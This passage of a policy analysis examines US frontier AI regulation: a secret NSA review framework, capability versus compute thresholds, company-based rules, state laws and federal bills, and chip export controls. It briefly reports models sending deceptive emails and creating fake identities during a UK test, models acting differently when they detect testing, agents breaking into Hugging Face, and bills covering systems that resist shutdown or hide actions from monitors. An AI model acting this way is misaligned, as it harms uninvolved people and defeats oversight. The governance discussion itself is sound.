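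Even the companies involved may not know exactly what they agreed to. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that they had sent back edits to a draft, but officials did not let them photograph the final version, so they were essentially relying on memory. One source said the government's definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies, "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish.

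### How the government has used the process

The first case came on 26 June, before the framework was finished. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration had asked for the limit because of security concerns, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it as "bad news". Fortune (2026) described the limited release as part of a broader shift in how the government approaches frontier AI. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

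The wait lasted less than two weeks, but De Mooy notes that nobody had defined when the review period began, what could extend it or what would happen when it ended. Roughly 100 organisations had early access, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

Astra went through a voluntary government review, which Altman called a "productive process", before its release in September. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all the models" but did not name the companies taking part. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the agency has tested, or how often it has found one that needed changes.

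The administration has since added more voluntary measures. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. In October federal agencies issued ten recommended practices for handling incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices address incidents like the Hugging Face break-in more directly than the August framework does, but companies don't have to follow them.

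### The dispute over secrecy

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and two weeks after that OpenAI agreed to limit its own release. The centre sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing fits that account but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate with the government, which is also its customer.

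Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours lighter regulation, also called the process "de facto" licensing. But the Center for American Progress thinks a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Its main fear is favouritism, and it points out that under a secret process, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other.

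Smaller companies have a commercial complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open models had little part in the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework's text published. Nolan found that some of these developers feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Others thought escaping the review would help companies trying to catch up. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

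The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the test secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. De Mooy accepts this but wants officials to publish the types of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the procedure. Export rules for encryption worked this way for decades. The government published thresholds for key length so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

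That precedent supports compute thresholds better than capability thresholds. An engineer can read key length from a product's design, and a developer can calculate training compute from its plans, but nobody can read hacking ability from a design. If a capability threshold were public, a developer would know what officials were looking for but would still have to test the model to find out whether it qualified.

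The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on money from AI developers. But they do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies.

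The public may also have lost a source of information in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration about reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are correct, secrecy now extends well beyond the NSA's classified benchmark, to civilian testing.

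### What a test can establish

Even a well-designed capability threshold relies on tests, and their results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A model may refuse to write an attack that it is capable of writing, so developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses the centre. Testers also have to decide how much time to allow, which tools to provide and how many attempts to make. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, while one who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success.

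Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability either. Suppose a model fails all 50 independent attempts to break into a test network. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.058. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The table shows how many consecutive failures testers would need to see to lower the highest plausible success rate to a given level. Because an attacker can usually keep trying, it also shows what each rate would mean over 100 independent attempts.

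| Failures in testing, with no successes | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Testers can easily ask a model 3,000 short questions. But if each attempt at a task takes an agent a day and costs $1,000, testing one model on that one task costs $300,000 for 300 attempts and $3 million for 3,000.

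These figures also assume that the attacker's task resembles the test. Fifty failures against one network are little evidence of how the model would perform against a network with different software, or for an attacker who gives it better tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in its tests of the model's behaviour doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

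Tests also become less informative over time. Once the leading models all score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. This is a particular problem for the EU, whose definition depends on comparing models. The questions may also leak into training data, so that a high score reflects memory instead of ability. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data it keeps hidden from developers. This slows the leakage, but models can still improve until the tests are too easy.

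Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, gave two models internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. A sealed test network would have protected those people, but the test would have been a less realistic measure of the models' abilities.

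A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in real use. OpenAI advises readers of the Astra system card to weigh the test results alongside the card's findings on test awareness.

The most awkward limitation of a capability trigger for a legislator is timing. A company can estimate training compute before it starts, but it can only forecast capabilities, usually from smaller models, until it can test the trained model. By then the company may already be using the model internally. Better tools or further training can also give the same product new abilities after the test. A capability trigger therefore requires testing during development and after major changes, as well as before release.

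### An agency's definition or a filter with tests

Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update the definition regularly in consultation with companies. Maldonado argues that compute has weaknesses as a basis for the definition, citing distillation and an Epoch AI projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030. Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, also favour having a capable body regularly update which models a policy covers.

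A technical agency is much better placed than a legislature to judge which cyber or biological abilities matter, and it can revise a test in weeks. But a definition based only on capability is circular, because a developer can't know whether the law covers its model until somebody has tested it. Either every developer, including universities and small firms, must run expensive tests, or the agency must choose which models to test. To choose, it needs a cheap indicator that a model might be dangerous, and training compute is the obvious candidate.

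De Mooy would combine the two, much as Heim and Koessler proposed, but the public threshold for initial screening could be based on either compute or capability. Officials would also look for important changes after training and consider how widely people use the model and whether its weights are public.

To see what screening by compute adds, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, five of them dangerous. A test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In this example, a compute threshold selects 30 models, including four of the five dangerous ones.

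| Approach | Models tested | Dangerous models caught, on average | Harmless models flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 1,000 | 4.5 | About 50 |
| Test only models above the compute threshold | 30 | 3.6 | About 1 |

Testing every model catches about one more dangerous model a year than screening first, but it costs over 30 times as much and wrongly flags about 50 harmless models. The screen is clearly worth using if an undetected model could cause only a minor data breach. But if it could help someone start a pandemic, missing one more a year would be intolerable, and the legislature would need another way to find that model.

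The EU already has a capability trigger, since the Commission can designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. An American law could give a technical agency the same power, letting it bring a distilled or biological model under the law when there was specific evidence of danger. The law could also require a company to report any model that passed the company's own capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, whatever its training compute. Combining a compute threshold with these triggers therefore seems better than using a capability definition alone.

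Either design needs an agency that can require a test. CAISI relies on developers' agreement, and Executive Order 14409 lets them refuse. A company that suspected its model would cross the threshold would have the strongest reason to refuse.

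## Should the law regulate companies rather than models?

A law that imposes extra duties on any developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model gives developers a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise this problem with capability triggers in their Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They prefer entity-based regulation and would apply the law to any company that spends enough on advanced AI, whatever its models can do.

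### Why the company might be the better target

Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models. If a law requires disclosures for every new model, someone has to decide how much change makes a model new. A low bar would require paperwork for every small adjustment, while a high bar would miss changes that matter. Compute thresholds raise similar questions. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, does all the computation they use count as training? If a covered model invents a way to train its successors with far less compute, does the law still cover them? States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state but not in another.

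A company-based law could avoid many of these questions. Each company would regularly report whether any of its models had shown major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any big decision likely to make its AI much more capable or more dangerous, whether or not its engineers would call the result a new model. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "major", but they would be judging risk rather than whether a model is new.

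Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the danger has little to do with any particular model. A foreign spy might steal a secret training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. One model might be a skilled agent that knows nothing unusual about biology, while a weaker model in the same company knows a lot about making pathogens but can't carry out a plan. Testing each model separately might reveal nothing alarming. The developer's own use of its models raises a similar problem, because the risk depends on what else the company connects them to.

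American law already regulates many banks and insurers according to their size and type. Their products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug law instead approves products one at a time, which works because a pill doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory. An AI company keeps running and updating its models after release, so in this respect it is much more like a bank than a drug maker.

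The comparison with banks helps show whom to regulate, but it is weaker evidence that regulation will work. Bank supervisors have inspectors and an agreed measure of safety, the capital a bank holds against possible losses, while AI laboratories have no equivalent measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not settle which duties companies should have, and the options they leave open range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

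Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow spending more easily than technical change, and the list of companies that spend this much changes more slowly than the list of leading models. But the sample text counts only research that aims at broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This repeats the vague comparison with people that causes trouble in the superintelligence bill. The vagueness makes no difference to the leading laboratories, which spend far more than $1 billion on research that plainly qualifies. But a company that spends $1.5 billion, including $600 million on software for its call centres, could argue that the $600 million doesn't count and that it is therefore below the threshold.

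### Is AI a product?

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht supports company-based rules because product law suits AI poorly. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to a criminal, so a regulator can't easily remove the harm and keep the benefit. If separate groups worried about scams, pathogens and jobs each win a restriction, nobody weighs the combined benefits lost against the harms prevented. Product law also depends on holding a maker or user responsible, which is harder when an agent works from vague instructions or for several people at once. It usually doesn't cover models that a company keeps for itself.

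The point about internal use is right, but the one about trade-offs is too broad. Drug regulators approve chemotherapy with severe side effects because the benefits are greater. The trade-off is harder to judge for AI because the benefits and harms often fall on different people. A patient who takes a cancer drug gets both, whereas a model might help millions of pupils and also help someone attack a hospital that has never used it.

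Leicht's example of smartphones is a problem for company-based rules too. If phones have damaged teenagers' mental health, no single device or app did it, so neither approving each product nor supervising each company separately would have prevented the harm. Leicht would put rules on the inputs to AI, such as companies and computing power, and accept some scams and job losses in exchange for a major new technology. That isn't a good reason to give up rules on hiring or credit, which can exist alongside rules for developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the most advanced AI and leave room for other laws.

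### American laws test both the model and the company

No American law has adopted the Carnegie trigger. The three state laws on frontier AI and two bills in the House of Representatives all combine a test of the model or system with a test of the company. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy almost word for word the definitions in California's SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces.

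| Law or bill | Test of the model or system | Test of the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | Heavier duties if revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
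| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Same | Over the past 36 months, "large" means revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; "very large" means above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | In House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Computing that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices | Offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year | In House committee |

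The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations whose computing cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended version replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

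All three state laws require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. In New York and Illinois, the framework must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. These duties concern how a company behaves, so they resemble what Ball and Ramakrishnan want, but they apply only to frontier models. A company could leave a secret training method unprotected without breaking the rule on securing weights, and its framework need not cover its smaller models.

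The states differ more in how they check compliance. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, and large developers will share the office's costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers sell the same models in every state.

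### What counts as a catastrophe

The state laws share SB 53's definition of *catastrophic risk*, with its threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
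- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes a lot. If criminals used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 businesses in unconnected frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold.

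The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the same casualty and damage figures in its definition but counts help with a weapon if the help "is not publicly available", whether or not it is expert-level. It also adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, so it would cover a major cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs a model. SB 53 appears not to cover that case.

The bill changes the definition of a *critical safety incident* even more. Under the state laws, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the state laws would require a developer to report a similar case only if it met another part of the definition, for example because the model deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater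 risk of catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would probably have to report it as a loss of control. The federal wording is much better, because officials need to learn about stolen weights before somebody uses them.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. A company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below.

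| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer: has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an independent audit every year; report every three months on the catastrophic risks of internal use; register and pay a fee |
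| Very large frontier developer | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are adequate; respond to the verifier's recommendations |

The lowest tier requires very little of developers. When a developer reports on a new model, it must include any assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its safety framework, but only large developers need a framework. A smaller developer may therefore have no assessments to report.

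For large developers, the bill would correct a weakness in SB 53, which lets each company decide how strict its framework is. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

The auditor checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework. The verifier also judges whether those promises were good enough, and must have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. After each assessment, the company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has a week to say whether the plan is adequate.

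The standard is unusual because it compares risks with benefits. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $20 billion and sees a 1% chance of it causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to tell 1% from 5%. The standard meets Leicht's demand for a way to weigh trade-offs, but it could approve a model with a frightening chance of disaster because it is very useful to other people.

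Verifiers may also find it hard to stay independent. The bill bans them from having conflicts of interest and lets the government revoke their licences if models they approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. But only a handful of companies would be in the top tier, so losing one client could ruin a verifier. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their own wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The threat of losing a licence would therefore be their main incentive to work carefully.

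The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is less than 2% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer is in the lowest tier.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could apply for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could continue only if the Secretary made new findings.

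This is a big improvement on the export-control letter that shut down Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June. Every order would have to describe the danger and set out the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift them, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But a future administration could still try to justify a letter like the one to Anthropic by citing a different danger.

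The limits on the courts are harder to defend. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days, more than twice as long as the Fable shutdown, without a judge examining the evidence.

It is also unclear how close a disaster must be. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill may already allow that, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present even if the disaster is years away. That reading would make the power very broad, so Congress should say which meaning it intends.

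The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after an incident. Its threshold for harm is much lower. An incident counts if a system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It also counts if a system resists a shutdown or hides its actions from monitors, even if this causes no damage. A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

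Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it may not cover a similar event. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI had not released the model, and the break-in began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception ended when the agents reached another company's servers. But a company's lawyers would rely on the words "other structured testing", which have no such limit.

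### Four companies

Consider four invented companies. All except the conglomerate have trained a model above 10^26 operations.

- The large lab earned $20 billion last year and has spent $40 billion on AI over three years.
- The research lab has earned $40 million in its history, all of it last year. It has spent $3 billion on AI, including $2 billion last year.
- The mid-sized lab earned $300 million last year, its first year of sales. It has spent $2 billion on AI, including $1.2 billion last year.
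- The conglomerate earns $80 billion a year and spends $5 billion of it on general AI research, but its largest model took only 3×10^25 operations.

The table shows how the laws and bills would treat them, along with the sample trigger from the Carnegie paper.

| Company | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Carnegie sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | All duties | Very large | Covered | Covered |
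| Research lab | Basic duties only | Lowest tier | Not covered | Covered |
| Mid-sized lab | Basic duties only | Large | Not covered | Covered |
| Conglomerate | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

The research lab avoids the heavier state duties because its revenue is below $500 million. It spends three times the amount on AI required for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but its revenue is $10 million too low. That may change, because the federal bill adds up revenue over 36 months. If the lab earns another $40 million this year, its total will reach $80 million and it will become a large developer. Under the state laws, it could earn $40 million every year and never need a safety framework.

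State and federal rules differ most for the mid-sized lab. California, New York and Illinois would not require it to publish a framework, but the FRONTIER Act would, along with an annual audit. The federal bill would also apply sooner to a growing company, because the company's figures would be checked every month. If a lab made its first sale in January 2027 and earned $5 billion by December, the states would not treat it as large until 2028.

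The state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not cover the conglomerate, whatever its revenue, because it has never trained a big enough model. The Kill Switch Act's threshold applies to the cost of the computing used to develop a *system*. Training one model with 3×10^25 operations takes about 17 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, the total is about $51 million, well below the threshold. But if the conglomerate sells an agent that combines three such models, the total is about $152 million, and the bill would cover the conglomerate if it also earned $500 million from the agent.

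The Kill Switch Act tests companies, but it still requires a definition of a new model, because even the large lab's coverage depends on what counts as one system. A system released this year earned nothing last year. If the lab's older products earned enough, it would probably have to keep a switch for the new system too, but a company whose first successful product came out this year would not be covered until January.

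### Does size measure danger?

A small company can build a dangerous model, particularly if it distils a larger one or specialises in biology. The legislators behind these laws know this, and the findings of a separate frontier bill before the Illinois General Assembly state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

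Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules would not be enough in that situation, but argue that the leading companies would still create distinctive risks, because new abilities usually appear at these companies first and officials need to learn about them early. For dangers that have spread to many smaller developers, they recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, though they admit they have no very good answer.

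In the hybrid laws, a company's size mostly indicates whether it can afford the duties. It is sensible to excuse a small laboratory from an annual audit on those grounds, but it should still have to report the theft of its model. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act are right to require incident reports from every frontier developer. However, they still miss dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and no revenue or spending test can fix that as long as a company must first meet the compute threshold.

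### Laboratories with nothing to sell

Revenue is a poor test of which AI companies to regulate, because investors fund years of research before a product exists. A laboratory could use its best model only to design better ones, earning almost nothing while creating the internal risks that company-based regulation is meant to address.

The FRONTIER Act partly solves this by adding a spending test and setting its revenue threshold at $50 million, far below the states' $500 million. But a company must meet both tests to be covered, so the research lab with $3 billion is still exempt from the framework and the audit. Congress could drop the revenue test. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor, whether the money came from customers or investors.

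A company might also try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators have long dealt with this tactic, and all five texts count a company's affiliates for at least part of the test. The state texts include companies under direct or indirect control, while the FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the Act could miss a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, presumably because of a drafting mistake. None of these rules would count the revenue of a rich investor that owns a large share of a laboratory without controlling it.

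### Foreign developers and published weights

New York's law covers frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a foreign company that sells access there has the same duties as an American one. Enforcement is easy if the company has American offices or customers to lose, but much harder if it only publishes its weights online and earns nothing in the United States.

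Any rule aimed at developers has this weakness, including one based only on compute. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses it by applying to whoever operates a system and offers it to others. For example, an American cloud company that earned $500 million from running a foreign model would need a way to switch the model off. The bill would not help with a copy that a criminal runs on their own computers.

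The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also extend to modified versions of a suspended model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so they don't bind someone who downloaded the weights before the order and works alone.

### Who gains from costly rules?

Large companies can sometimes benefit from regulation because they spread its cost over more sales. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of the large lab's revenue but 25% of the research lab's. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high threshold protects small companies from this burden. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, similarly justified its tiers by saying that not every developer should face the same regulation (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill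 to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Thresholds create some odd incentives. Suppose the mid-sized lab reaches $490 million in annual revenue and could sell another $20 million of services in December. If it would make $6 million in profit on those sales, but crossing the threshold would bring extra duties that cost $10 million, it would do better to delay the sales until January. Such delays would matter little in a fast-growing industry, because the lab would probably cross the threshold the next year anyway.

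Big companies gain a more lasting advantage from their influence over the standards. The state laws call for developers to follow industry best practices, which the largest companies do most to shape. Under the FRONTIER Act, those companies would also be the only ones required to hire licensed verifiers, and customers might treat a good assessment as a government seal of approval. Congress could reduce this advantage by letting smaller developers opt for the same assessment at a subsidised price.

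The bill is likely to change before anyone has to comply with it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. The disclosures and audits would suit a company-based law well, because recursive self-improvement happens inside the developer, often before there is a finished model to test.

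## Should regulation reach chips and data centres?

A laboratory in Beijing can ignore an American audit rule more easily than it can do without American chips. Some rules therefore put duties on whoever makes, sells, hosts or rents computing hardware, even if they never train a model. California and the EU, by contrast, use computing power only to decide which developers have duties.

### Why hardware looks governable

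*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for regulating chips and data centres. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects. Large data centres are *detectable* because they fill big buildings and use a lot of power. Hardware is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Computing power is *quantifiable*, and the supply of chips is *concentrated*. In 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

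The biggest data centres are still easy to detect. In November 2026 Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the power capacity of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the researchers measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred a capacity of 286 megawatts. They checked this against the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). But satellite images can't show what a customer is computing or for whom.

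Excludability has held up worst, because a government can control a chip's export but doesn't hold the chip afterwards. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached China, about five times Horinger's capacity.

A country's total computing power is much harder to measure than a single chip's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the computing power Chinese models need. Both came to the equivalent of about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, but the researchers were confident only in the order of magnitude, largely because nobody knows how much China smuggles or rents. Nobody could enforce a national cap on computing power with estimates this rough. John Moolenaar, who chairs the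 House committee on China, has proposed such a cap, which would limit China's AI computing power to 10% of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

The supply of AI chips is still concentrated. These chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps put Huawei's total computing output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's. In 2028, the memory gap is forecast to shrink to 11-fold and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9-fold, which would raise Huawei's output to about 1% of Nvidia's.

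### What the rules cover

American export rules score a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table converts each rule's threshold into H100s.

| Measure | Who has the duty | Hardware covered | In H100s | Status |
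|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Exporters and resellers | Mainly chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and servers containing them | A third of one | In force |
| Remote-access rule | Exporters and overseas data centres | More than 12 million TPP for companies based in China and certain other countries | 760 | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| President Biden's 2023 order | Owners of computing clusters | Clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second | 50,000–100,000 | Revoked January 2025 |
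| Chip Security Act | Exporters | Chips in the export-control categories | As for export controls | In Congress |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Builders of data centres | Sites above 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled equipment; any site running AI "at scale" | At most 15,700 | Introduced March 2026 |

The figure for the 2023 order is a range because the order counted operations without specifying their precision. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. TPP avoids this problem by including the number of bits.

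### Licences to sell chips

The export controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for advanced AI. Before November, exporters needed a licence to send covered chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring (2026), guidance in May confirmed that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries, because officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. American companies operating in these five countries are exempt if their suppliers report each month.

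How much these controls restrict depends on which licences officials grant. According to Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing them case by case. One condition is that the United States has enough chips for itself. Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that supports the controls, calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

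### Renting instead of buying

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips in Malaysia could often rent them there. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter already needed a licence if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, but that requirement didn't cover smaller shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia similarly told data centres in November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, which left the rest open to Chinese ones.

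BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau, said the new rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Running at half their top speed, 760 H100s would take over eight years to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in California's law, but they could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about 100 days.

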